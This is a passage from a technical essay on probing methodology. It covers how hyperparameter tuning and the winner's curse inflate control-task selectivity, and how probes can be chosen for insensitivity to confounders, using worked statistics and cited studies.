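| 0.01 | 97.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| 0.1 | 96.5 | 55.0 | 41.5 |

Choosing the weight decay by accuracy on the real task and reusing it for the control probe gives a selectivity of 27.0. Tuning the control probe separately gives 97.0 − 78.0 = 19.0, and choosing the weight decay by selectivity gives 41.5.

These three procedures can never come out in a different order, though they can tie. Let $R(w)$ and $C(w)$ be the real and control accuracies with setting $w$, and let $w^*$ be the setting with the highest real accuracy. Then

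$$\max_w\,[R(w) - C(w)] \;\ge\; R(w^*) - C(w^*) \;\ge\; \max_w R(w) - \max_w C(w)$$

The first inequality holds because $w^*$ is one of the settings in the search. The second holds because $C(w^*)$ cannot be higher than the best control accuracy.

Reusing the settings shows how well a probe trained in exactly this way can memorise random labels, which helps the researcher interpret one result. Tuning the control probe separately shows how well the best probe in the family can memorise them. This supports a broader claim, such as that linear probes in general can extract tags more easily than random labels.

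If the control probe reuses settings chosen for the real task, they may suit the control task badly. Selectivity in bits includes the control probe's misfit, so a control probe that learns poorly because of a bad learning rate can raise selectivity just as much as one that lacks the capacity to memorise.

A single setting can greatly change a probe's accuracy. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained linear probes on the internal states of networks that had learned simple tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On one layer, a much stronger penalty on large weights lowered a probe's accuracy from 97.8% to 41.8%. That probe was learning real labels, but if a penalty that suited the real task lowered a control probe's accuracy by as much, the whole 56-point drop would count as selectivity.

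#### Recent practice

Mehrafarin and Konstas divided the questions into five parts and, for each part, trained a probe on the other four. Within those four parts, they compared eight penalties by cross-validation and kept the one with the highest AUROC on the real labels. The control probe for the held-out part used the same penalty.

The penalty was chosen without using the scoring questions, so the choice could not inflate the real probe's score. But another penalty might have worked better for the control labels, so the selectivities in the table above may be too high as estimates for linear probes in general. Unfinished training is unlikely to have raised them, because the optimisation ran until the gradient was almost zero.

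Training in *Steerable but Not Decodable* was much shorter. Each probe had only 30 weight updates, one per pass through the training data. The paper says that all the probes converged, but its only evidence is that their losses were finite. In the base Llama model, the median final training loss was 2.4 nats, the loss a probe would have if it gave every correct token a probability of about 9%. Longer training would probably not have helped the control probes much, since their test inputs were new. It might have improved the real probes, so some of the paper's negative results could be due to short training.

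Even when both sides get the same budget, the difference between them can depend on the size of that budget. An experiment by Jiang illustrates this, although it compares deletions rather than probes. Jiang trained a probe, deleted the direction it used from the network's states, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. As a control, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions.

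In a transformer that tracked bracket depth, deleting 32 directions found by probes removed 83% of the network's above-chance accuracy, while deleting 32 random directions removed 4%. When 100 of the layer's 128 directions were deleted, the loss was 93% for directions found by probes and 59% for random ones. The gap therefore shrank, even though each comparison deleted the same number of directions of both kinds.

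#### An analogy from seizure detection

Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, give an example of the effect equal tuning can have. They re-examined Dani and Liebe's claim that adapting models pretrained on brain recordings to a new dataset, CHB-MIT, greatly improved linear probes that detect seizures.

The largest reported gains were 36.2 and 29.5 AUROC points (one point is 0.01 AUROC). These gains had little to do with probe tuning. The released code started the adaptation from random weights instead of pretrained weights, and for one of the two models, the probe read the wrong layer while dropout was active. With both problems corrected, the gains on the original data split were −0.6 and 0.01 points.

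On other splits and a second set of recordings, one model still gained between 1.9 and 9.2 points when every probe followed a fixed training recipe. Johny and Sankoorikal then searched the same 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for every version of each model, with up to 500 passes through the data. Average gains across 18 comparisons ranged from −1.1 to 5.7 points. After a correction for overlap between the training sets, none of the positive effects was clearly different from zero, though six comparisons remained unresolved. Two gains of about 21 points under fixed recipes also shrank. Some of the apparent benefit of adaptation had therefore come from a recipe that suited the adapted models better.

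A control probe with settings chosen for the real task may be at a similar disadvantage, but giving it its own best settings is less clearly fair. In the seizure study, separate tuning was clearly fair because all the probes predicted the same labels. Selectivity is supposed to measure how much harder random labels are than real ones for a given kind of probe. Tuning the control's hidden size as well would usually select the largest size available, so we would learn little about a small probe.

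One compromise is for the real and control probes to share the settings that define the probe family, such as the number of hidden units, while researchers tune the training settings, learning rate and number of steps, separately for each. Weight decay could count as either kind of setting, so it makes sense to report selectivity both with a shared value and with separately tuned values. In the invented example, selectivity would be 27 points with shared weight decay and 19 with separate tuning. The control probe lost those 8 points by reusing a weight decay chosen for the real tags.

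## Why the winning setting's selectivity is overstated, and by how much

Researchers can fix the control labels, the data split and the probe family in advance and still report a selectivity that is too high. If they compare several settings on the same data and keep the most selective, part of the winner's lead is usually luck, so its selectivity tends to be lower on fresh data. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Selection optimism* is the amount by which the winner's selectivity in the comparison exceeds its expected selectivity on fresh data.

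Suppose three probes each have a true selectivity of 20 points, which is what they would average over unlimited new text. On one development set they score 19.2, 20.1 and 21.0. A researcher who keeps the third probe and reports 21.0 overstates its selectivity by one point. On another development set a different probe might score highest, but its score would probably still be above 20.

### The argument

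The reasoning has four steps:

1. Each measured selectivity is a true value plus noise, and the noise averages zero.
2. The researcher keeps the setting with the highest measured selectivity.
3. A setting is more likely to come out highest when its noise is favourable, so the winner's noise is positive on average.
4. On fresh data the noise averages zero again, so the winner's expected score there is just its true selectivity.

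In symbols, setting $j$ has a measured selectivity of $\hat S_j = S_j + e_j$, where $S_j$ is the true value and $e_j$ the noise. If $w$ is the winning setting, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat S_w] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \hat S_j\big] \;\ge\; \max_j S_j \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[S_w]$$

The first inequality holds because the highest measured score is at least as high as the measured score of the truly best setting, and that setting's measured score averages $\max_j S_j$. The second holds because no setting is truly better than the best one. Selection optimism is the difference between the two ends, so on average it cannot be negative. A single winner can still score below its true value by chance and do better on fresh data.

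Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give a simple version of this argument. Suppose $K$ settings are equally good, and each measured score is as likely to fall above the true value as below it. If the scores are independent, the chance that the highest one exceeds the true value is $1 - (1/2)^K$, which is about 97% for five settings.

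### How the optimism grows with the number of settings

The size of the optimism depends on the *standard error* $\sigma$, which is the typical size of the noise in one score. Take two equally good settings with independent, normally distributed noise. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

$$\max(e_1, e_2) = \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} + \frac{|e_1 - e_2|}{2}$$

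The first term averages zero and the second averages $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the winner's score is too high by about $0.56\sigma$. With $m$ equally good settings, the optimism is

$$\sigma\, c_m, \qquad c_m = m \int z\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{m-1}\, dz$$

Here $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has density $\varphi$ and cumulative distribution $\Phi$. Any of the $m$ draws can be the highest. A draw with value $z$ is the highest if the other $m-1$ all fall below $z$, which happens with probability $\Phi(z)^{m-1}$.

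| Settings compared ($m$) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 21 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism in standard errors ($c_m$) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.77 | 1.89 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The multiplier $c_m$ grows slowly with the number of models compared. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes in the lives of American teenagers and their families. They chose and evaluated the models on different data, citing the winner's curse. For 15,160 equally good models with independent noise, $c_m$ would be about 3.95, only about twice its value for 21. But the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so using a quarter of the data doubles the optimism.

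Settings are rarely all equally good. If the true selectivities of two settings differ by $\delta$, and the difference between their noise terms has a standard deviation of $\tau$, the optimism is

$$\tau\, \varphi(\delta/\tau)$$

With no true difference, this is $0.40\tau$. For independent noise, $\tau = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, which gives $0.56\sigma$ again. When the true difference is three times $\tau$, the optimism falls to about 1% of $0.40\tau$, so the score of a clear winner needs almost no correction. The optimism is largest when several settings are nearly tied, which is also when the choice among them matters least.

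### Correlated settings

Researchers normally score all the settings on the same words, so some of the noise is common to all of them. A development set with many unusual sentences may lower every probe's score, but luck that affects all the probes equally cannot decide which one wins. If the noise terms of any two settings have a correlation of $\rho$, only the part that they do not share counts, and the optimism becomes

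$$\sigma \sqrt{1-\rho}\; c_m$$

If the noise in different settings' scores has a correlation of 0.75, the winner's selectivity is overstated by half as much as it would be with independent noise. Adjacent layers, or probes with slightly different weight decay, often make mistakes on the same words, so choosing among 16 layers may overstate selectivity much less than choosing among 16 independent options would. The shared noise still makes the winner's score uncertain, but doesn't push the score upwards.

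### Why selectivity can be noisier than accuracy

An accuracy of $p$ measured on $n$ independent examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Selectivity is the difference between two accuracies, and each has its own error:

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{real}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{control}}^2 - 2r\,\sigma_{\text{real}}\,\sigma_{\text{control}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two errors. Hewitt and Liang's MLP-1 tagging probe with ten hidden units scored 97.2% on real tags and 80.6% on control tags, using a development set of 40,117 words. The standard errors are about 0.08 points for the real accuracy and 0.20 for the control accuracy. The control figure is larger because $p(1-p)$ is greatest at 50%. If the errors are independent, the standard error of selectivity is 0.21 points, over two and a half times that of accuracy.

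The noise in selectivity would be smaller if the two errors were positively correlated, for instance because both probes fail on words that are hard to identify from their vectors. But even a perfect correlation would leave 0.12 points of noise here, which is still more than accuracy has. Selectivity can be less noisy than accuracy only if the two errors are strongly correlated and accuracy on the control task is not much noisier than accuracy on the real task.

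The random assignment of control labels is another source of luck. If "the" and "a" are assigned the same tag, a small probe has an easier task than if they are assigned different ones. Testing on new sentences would not correct for this, because each word would keep its tag. A researcher has to draw new labels and retrain the control probe to find out how much the assignment matters.

The random draw of control labels hardly affected control accuracy in Jiang's experiments. Jiang trained control probes on ten random shuffles of the labels for each of three separately trained networks, and the average control accuracy was within about 0.002 of the baseline for every task, architecture and layer. But Jiang swapped whole sequences of labels between inputs, and control accuracy may vary more between draws when probes can memorise a tag for each word. A single draw is also noisier than an average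 over 30 runs.

Training adds some randomness too. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three kinds of image classifier 50 times on each of three datasets. The standard deviation of test accuracy between runs was 0.13 to 0.69 points, depending on the classifier and dataset. If 21 equally good probes varied that much, the highest-scoring one would be 0.25 to 1.3 points above average from training randomness alone. Linear probes probably vary less, because with a weight penalty their training has a single best solution.

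### Why honest intentions do not remove the optimism

Training only one or two probes, without searching for a high score, does not rule out overstated selectivity. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain why in *The garden of forking paths*. They distinguish between running many tests to report the best and running a single test that would have been different if the data had turned out differently. They think researchers commonly do the second, without any sense of having fished for a result.

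Their invented example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when its questions concern health care or the military. An effect found only in men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect found only in women, because women might be more sensitive to context. A researcher could look at the data, run one reasonable test and find a significant result, though different data would have led to a different test.

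The same thing can happen with probes. Suppose a researcher tries ten hidden units and decides to stop there if the selectivity is at least as high as expected. Otherwise, they switch to weight decay and report that result, whatever it is. They never compare two scores and choose the higher one. But if the two settings are equally good, the noise is independent and the researcher's expectation equals the true selectivity, the average optimism is

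$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.80\sigma + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = 0.40\sigma$$

Half the time, the first score is too high by luck, by $0.80\sigma$ on average, and the researcher stops. Otherwise they report the second score, whose noise averages zero. The average overstatement is about 70% of what it would be if they openly chose the better of two settings. When the researcher stops early, the published paper would describe a single probe and show no sign of a search.

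Choosing the selection rule after seeing the results has a similar effect. Moving the accuracy floor by two points changed the winner among Hewitt and Liang's dependency-edge probes, and a researcher who had already seen the scores could give a sensible reason for either floor.

Gelman and Loken add that such choices would not be a huge problem if the real differences and the samples were large and the measurement errors were small. Whether a search for selectivity meets these conditions depends mainly on how much data it uses.

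### Two estimates

The figures in the table are estimates from the formula for equally good settings with independent noise, not published measurements. The large sweep has the dimensions of Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment, in which each kind of probe had a default and 20 alternative settings. The small search compares 16 layers on 100 test examples, with accuracies near 10% on both the real and control tasks.

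| | Large sweep | Small search |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 40,117 | 100 |
| Options | 21 | 16 |
| Standard error of selectivity (points) | 0.21 to 0.26 | 4.2 |
| Selection optimism (points) | 0.4 to 0.5 | 7.5 |

In the large sweep, the standard error is 0.21 points when the control probe scores 80.6%, as the ten-unit MLP-1 did, and 0.26 points when it scores 50%. Multiplying by 1.89 gives an overstatement of about half a point at most. Cutting MLP-1 from 1,000 hidden units to ten raised its selectivity by 12.1 points, so luck in the search cannot explain that gain. But it could easily explain the 0.4-point difference between the default MLP-1 and the same probe with dropout.

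Half a point is probably too high an estimate of the overstatement in the 2019 results. The settings differed widely in quality, their errors were presumably correlated, and Hewitt and Liang did not simply take the most selective probe.

In the small search, each accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/100} = 0.03$. The standard error of their difference is $0.03\sqrt{2} \approx 0.042$, and multiplying by 1.77 gives 0.075. If no layer had any true selectivity, we would still expect the best layer to show 0.075, which is above the threshold of 0.05 used in *Steerable but Not Decodable*. In about nine in ten such searches, at least one layer would pass. Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but here the search alone would have produced the high selectivity.

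Choosing the layer by accuracy, and then measuring selectivity on the same examples, would reduce the optimism only a little, to $0.03 \times 1.77 \approx 0.053$, which is still slightly above 0.05. The search would still favour layers where chance raised the real probe's accuracy, but no longer those where chance lowered the control probe's. Correlation between layers would reduce the optimism more. With a correlation of 0.75, the 0.075 from choosing by selectivity would fall to about 0.037.

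#### Clustered examples

Both estimates assume that the examples are independent, which is rarely true of language data. Words from one article share a topic and a style. In the control task, all the tokens of a word type also have the same label, so the probe tends to get them all right or all wrong. If examples come in clusters of $b$, and results within a cluster have a correlation of $\kappa$, the variance of an accuracy is larger by a factor of

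$$1 + (b-1)\kappa$$

Suppose the 100 examples are 20 words, each in five differently worded prompts, and each probe gets a word's five prompts either all right or all wrong. The variance is then five times as large, and the optimism rises from 0.075 to about 0.17. In the large sweep, even a fourfold increase in variance would raise the optimism only to about one point.

### Simulations in which the truth is known

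To test how much selection inflates a classifier's apparent accuracy, Varma and Simon simulated at least 1,000 datasets per experiment, each with 40 samples in two equal classes. Each sample had 6,000 made-up gene measurements that differed between the classes only by chance, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%.

They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the others. They then recorded the lowest error across all settings and tested the chosen classifier on 20,000 new samples.

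| Classifier | Mean error in cross-validation (%) | Mean error on fresh samples (%) | Datasets with a gap above 20 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8 | 50.0 | 22.2 |
| Support vector machine | 41.7 | 50.0 | 25.3 |

With 40 independent samples and a true error of 50%, the standard error is 7.9 points. The optimism of 12.2 points for shrunken centroids is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, which is what the formula gives for ten independent settings. The optimism for the support vector machine is 8.3 points, which matches only about four independent settings, although Varma and Simon searched a grid of values for two hyperparameters. One likely reason is that neighbouring points on the grid gave similar classifiers. The comparison is rough because cross-validation scores do not behave exactly like scores on independent samples.

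Selection can also lead to a worse choice. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tuned a classifier on 1,000 random samples of 64 points from a known distribution. As tuning continued, the average cross-validation error kept falling, but the average true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because further tuning only fitted the settings to chance features of each sample.

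Cawley and Talbot attribute this to variance in the score used to choose settings. A score that is right on average can still lead to poor choices if it varies a lot from sample to sample. When they chose settings using 100 different validation sets of 64 points, the resulting classifiers ranged from far too simple to far too complex. With 256 points per set, the choices clustered more closely around the best settings.

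Having more settings to tune usually made test performance worse on real data. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that had one scale setting for all its input features with a more flexible version that had a separate setting for each. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse. But on 13 benchmarks, it was significantly better on only one and significantly worse on most. On a benchmark called *heart*, with 170 training examples and 13 features, it had the better cross-validation score but a test error of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. It had a lower test error on *image*, which had 1,300 training examples, at 2.2% compared with 3.0%.

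They also warn that evaluating classifiers on the data used to choose their settings favours those most prone to this problem. A similar bias could affect comparisons between probe families. If a researcher searches 21 MLP settings but trains only one linear probe, only the best MLP's selectivity includes selection optimism.

### Measured sizes in probing studies

The largest measured effect comes from a study of electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity in the brain. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) trained linear probes on the internal layers of six neural networks for EEG data, using pretrained and randomly initialised versions of each network on three datasets. For each of the 36 combinations, they compared the highest test score of any layer with the test score of the layer that scored highest on separate validation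 data.

Choosing the layer on test data raised the reported score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. It also reversed the conclusion in nine of the 36 comparisons, where the layer chosen on test data scored higher than the network's output layer but the layer chosen on validation data scored more than 0.01 lower. For one network's probe for Alzheimer's disease, an advantage of 0.006 over the output layer became a deficit of 0.139. Selection did not create all of the advantages, since an intermediate layer kept a genuine one in 11 comparisons, by as much as 0.202.

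The difference that Jeon and colleagues measured includes both selection optimism and any true inferiority of the layer that did best on validation data. If the validation and test sets were equally large samples from the same population, both would lead to equally good layers on average, and the average difference would equal the optimism. But one dataset had 520 validation examples and 2,600 test examples, and in another the two sets came from different people. The average difference of 0.034 may therefore somewhat overestimate the optimism.

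Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found smaller differences. They probed 16 language models for properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter, using 12 layers per model and about 800 examples per task. They divided the examples into three parts and, for each part, chose the layer with the highest accuracy on the other two. Taking the best layer overall instead raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

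The next table gives these results with the averages for each EEG dataset, calculated from the 12 comparisons that Jeon and colleagues report for it.

| Task | Examples scored | Measure | Average gain from choosing on the scoring data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, Alzheimer's disease | 159 | AUROC | 0.075 |
| EEG, four imagined movements | 1,152 | accuracy | 0.016 |
| EEG, two imagined movements | 2,600 | AUROC | 0.011 |
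| Spelling properties of words | about 800 | accuracy | 0.001 to 0.019 |

Sample size explains much of the spread. The EEG gain falls from 0.075 to 0.011 as the number of examples rises from 159 to 2,600, although the tasks and measures also differ. The 159 recordings come from only four people, and this clustering probably contributes to the largest value. The number of layers compared explains less of the spread because it was modest in all these studies.

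For the spelling tasks, the formula gives an optimism of about 0.029 for 12 equally good layers, 800 independent examples and an accuracy of 50%. The measured gains are lower, as expected if the layers' errors are correlated or some layers are clearly better than others. Acharya and colleagues also note a flaw that could hide some of the optimism. The probes whose accuracy determined the layer for one part of the data had trained partly on that part, so the choice was not fully independent of the examples used to score it.

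Two studies of whether a language model's answers are true used nested cross-validation, which chooses the settings again in each round and scores the winner on data not used to choose it. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports an optimistic bias of at most 0.010. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared nested with ordinary cross-validation on two models. The AUROC from ordinary cross-validation was 0.005 higher than the nested one on Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower on GPT-2-Large.

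Cho and colleagues conclude that choosing settings did not inflate their results, but their comparison of ordinary and nested cross-validation is weak evidence for this. They always compressed the representation to eight dimensions in the ordinary procedure but chose among ten options in the nested one, so the ordinary score was not the score of a winning setting. On GPT-2-Large, the ordinary score was lower than the nested one, perhaps only because eight dimensions was a poor choice for that model.

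All these figures are for accuracy or AUROC, and nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how much selection inflates selectivity. With the same layers and examples, the inflation could be larger than these figures, because choosing by selectivity also favours settings whose control probe scored low by chance. It could be smaller if the real and control probes make many of the same mistakes.

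## A test of choosing probes by their insensitivity to a named confounder

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, chose some probes by accuracy and others by selectivity, then scored the chosen probes on separate data. Klein counts a probe as selective if its score does not respond to another attribute that is correlated with the target, whereas control tasks measure selectivity with random labels.

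Suppose a probe is meant to detect whether a restaurant review praises the service. People who like the service often like the food too, so the probe's score may partly reflect what the review says about the food. Food sentiment is then a *confounder* (Klein's term is "nuisance"). A probe can be very bad at memorising random labels and still depend heavily on a confounder.

### Why accuracy can miss a confounder

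Klein gives a short proof. Let the target $T$ and the confounder $N$ each be 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $s_2$ gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to reviews that criticise it. Every positive example still scores above every negative one, so $s_2$ has an AUROC of 1, like $s_1$. But rewriting only the remarks about food changes $s_2$ by 0.5 and leaves $s_1$ the same.

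Something similar happens with real probes. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained linear probes to detect 148 kinds of object from the internal states of an image classifier. For each object, they collected images that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing it, and trained a second probe to detect those images. The second probes were trained without any examples of the object, yet they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

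*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a linear probe can use the confounder's features even when the target's own features allow perfect classification. This happens when the probe is trained to maximise its margin and the confounder's features separate the examples closest to the decision boundary.

### How Klein measured sensitivity

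Klein used four pairs of target and confounder, and tested each probe with edits that were meant to change only the confounder.

| Texts | Target | Confounder | Edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | opinion of the service | opinion of the food | 86 of 210 |
| Biographies | surgeon or nurse | gender | 1,451 of 1,561 |
| Product reviews | negative opinion | negation ("not", "never") | 834 of 1,427 |
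| Product reviews | negative opinion | first person ("I", "my") | 736 of 1,083 |

The probes read the internal states of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, averaged over all the tokens in a text. Each model and pair had 70 standard linear probes, ten on each of seven layers. One of the ten used the difference between the average vectors of the two classes, five used logistic regression with different penalties, and four used partial least squares, which first compresses the vectors to a few directions that vary with the target.

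Klein sampled the training texts so that target and confounder agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of them. At 90%, for instance, nine in ten reviews that praised the service also praised the food. Agreement of 90% is equivalent to a correlation coefficient of 0.8, and the comparison of selection criteria uses this level throughout.

Crowd workers had already written the restaurant edits. For the biographies, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. It also rephrased the product reviews, for example by turning "doesn't work" into "fails". Two language models then judged each pair of texts without knowing which was the original. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found that the confounder had changed, the target had not, and nothing else important had changed. For the product reviews, Klein used a word list instead of the judges to check that the confounder had changed.

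A probe's sensitivity is the average change in its score when an edit flips the confounder, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{average change in score from the edit}}{\text{average score for } T=1 \;-\; \text{average score for } T=0}$$

A sensitivity of 0.5 means that changing the confounder moves the score by half the distance between the two classes. The sign is positive if the score moves in the direction consistent with the training correlation. For comparison, Klein made placebo edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms. The median absolute change from these edits was only 0.01 to 0.06.

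### Three criteria for choosing a probe

Klein chose probes on development data in several ways, of which three matter most here:

- **Accuracy** is the AUROC for the target on texts with the same 90% agreement as the training data.
- **Conflict cases** are texts in which target and confounder disagree, such as a review that praises the service and criticises the food. This criterion is the AUROC for the target on these texts alone.
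- **Leakage** measures how well the probe's score predicts the confounder among texts with the same target:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} \left| \text{AUROC}(s \to N \mid T = t) - 0.5 \right|$$

The leakage rule selects the probe with the least leakage among those whose accuracy is within 0.01 of the best. Leakage and conflict cases both require confounder labels, but neither uses the edits, so the edits can independently test whether a criterion selected a good probe.

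### Results

Probes with practically the same accuracy varied widely in sensitivity. On restaurant reviews with Qwen, nine probes were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, and their sensitivities ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. On biographies, 65 of the 70 probes were equivalent, with sensitivities from 0.09 to 0.42.

The table gives the test sensitivity of the chosen probes, averaged over three training samples. Brackets show the change in AUROC compared with choosing by accuracy. Klein added 35 probes with the confounder projected out for the last column.

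| Texts and confounder | Model | Accuracy | Conflict cases | Leakage rule | Conflict cases, with extra probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, food | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.50 (−0.013) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| Restaurants, food | Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 (−0.005) | 0.27 (−0.004) | 0.11 (−0.004) |
| Biographies, gender | Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.09 (−0.004) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
| Biographies, gender | Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 (−0.002) | 0.12 (−0.006) | 0.02 (−0.002) |
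| Products, negation | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.000) | 0.07 (−0.007) | 0.00 (0.000) |
| Products, negation | Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 (0.000) | 0.06 (−0.004) | 0.00 (−0.001) |
| Products, first person | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.07 (−0.002) |
| Products, first person | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.002) | 0.08 (−0.007) | 0.04 (−0.003) |

Among the standard probes, choosing by conflict cases lowered sensitivity wherever the most accurate probe was noticeably sensitive, with very little loss of accuracy. The improvement was limited by the available probes, however. On restaurant reviews with Qwen, every standard probe within 0.01 of the best accuracy had a sensitivity of at least 0.46, so the chosen "service" probe still responded strongly to remarks about food.

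The leakage rule did about as well in most settings but slightly worse for negation, possibly because negation is part of how people express opinions. If negative reviews with "not" tend to be milder than those without it, a good sentiment score will differ between them, and the rule will penalise that difference. The increase is only 0.02 to 0.03, within the range of changes that placebo edits produce.

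Klein also tried subtracting leakage from accuracy, which is similar in form to control-task selectivity. On biographies with Qwen, choosing by this score lowered sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.11 but reduced AUROC by 0.021, a much larger loss than from choosing by conflict cases.

Accuracy was not always a misleading guide. Among probes within 0.05 of the best AUROC, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 on restaurant reviews to 0.38 on biographies, both with Gemma. On restaurant reviews, the more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive. But a researcher cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the more accurate probes are also the less sensitive ones.

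### Removing the confounder or the correlation

The largest improvements in the table came from the extra probes. To build these, Klein took texts with the same target but different values of the confounder, found the average difference between their vectors, and projected it out before training a logistic probe.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the projection, so a researcher who can project out the confounder seems to gain little by choosing probes by conflict cases instead of accuracy. For one training sample, Klein also chose among the extra probes by accuracy alone. The chosen probes' sensitivity on restaurant reviews with Qwen was 0.34, the same as the three-sample average for probes chosen by conflict cases. In the other settings, the two figures differed by at most 0.05.

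Projection still left some sensitivity, especially to food. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) reports that even LEACE, a leading method for erasing a concept from representations, generalises poorly to unseen data. Klein's simpler projection may have a similar problem, because it also relies on differences estimated from the training texts.

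Removing the correlation from the training data worked even better. For the same training sample, the most accurate logistic probe on restaurant reviews with Qwen had a sensitivity of 0.83 when target and confounder agreed in 90% of the training texts, and 0.13 when they agreed in half. With Gemma, the sensitivity fell from 0.63 to zero.

In the two product-review settings, correlation in the training sample seems to matter more than correlation in ordinary text. In the original reviews, negation occurs in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. Yet after training at 90% agreement, the reasonably accurate probes had a median sensitivity of 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

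*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support. The researchers trained probes for attributes such as sentiment and topic on artificial sentences, and varied how strongly two attributes were correlated. The probes identified the attributes about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, and less well beyond that. Klein's 70% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.4, and most of the accurate probes trained at that level had low sensitivity, except on restaurant reviews.

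### How choosing by conflict cases can go wrong

Klein points out that the score $s = -N$, which reverses the confounder, has an AUROC of 1 on conflict cases. If a review praises the service and criticises the food, $N$ is 0 and the score is 0. If it does the opposite, $N$ is 1 and the score is −1. The score therefore separates the two kinds of review perfectly, although it contains no information about the service beyond the service's correlation with the food. On ordinary data with 90% agreement, its AUROC would be 0.10.

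The problem is not limited to this extreme. If a probe's score is $T + \alpha N$ plus some noise, the average gap between positive and negative conflict cases is

$$(1 + 0) - (0 + \alpha) = 1 - \alpha$$

A score that does not depend on the confounder has a gap of 1, but one with $\alpha = -0.5$ has a gap of 1.5 and does better on conflict cases, so the criterion favours overcorrection. The leakage rule does not, because leakage rises as $\alpha$ moves away from 0 in either direction. But a constant score has no leakage, so the rule needs its accuracy requirement.

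In the main settings, the chosen probes did not overcorrect noticeably, probably because a probe trained on positively correlated data rarely learns to reverse the confounder. But an additional experiment on toxic comments shows the danger of ignoring accuracy. The confounder was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. When the probes read only the last token of each comment, choosing them by conflict cases lowered sensitivity from 0.67 to 0.09 but reduced AUROC by 0.156. Klein left toxic comments out of the main results because the judges rejected most of the edits.

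Kumar and colleagues had already proposed a measure that can detect overcorrection. They divide a classifier's accuracy on conflict cases by that of a "clean" classifier, trained on texts that all have the same value of the confounder. The score is the distance of this ratio from 1, so zero is best. If the clean classifier gets 80% of conflict cases right, a classifier that reverses the confounder and gets 100% right scores $|1 - 1/0.8| = 0.25$. If the clean classifier also gets 100% right, the reversed one scores zero, and the measure can't detect the overcorrection.

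Another option is to measure error on each of the four combinations of target and confounder, and choose the settings with the lowest error on the worst combination. *Just Train Twice* (2021) tunes image and text classifiers by this *worst-group error*. A probe that predicted the opposite of the confounder would do very badly, since it would be wrong whenever target and confounder agree. However, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) warns that worst-group loss is a noisy criterion. Tuning one algorithm by it sometimes gave a higher worst-group loss than tuning by total loss.

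### How far to trust the edits

Klein's main results depend on edits that change the confounder and nothing else. The two judges often disagreed about which edits did so. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18 for the negation edits and between 0.41 and 0.55 for the other three confounders.

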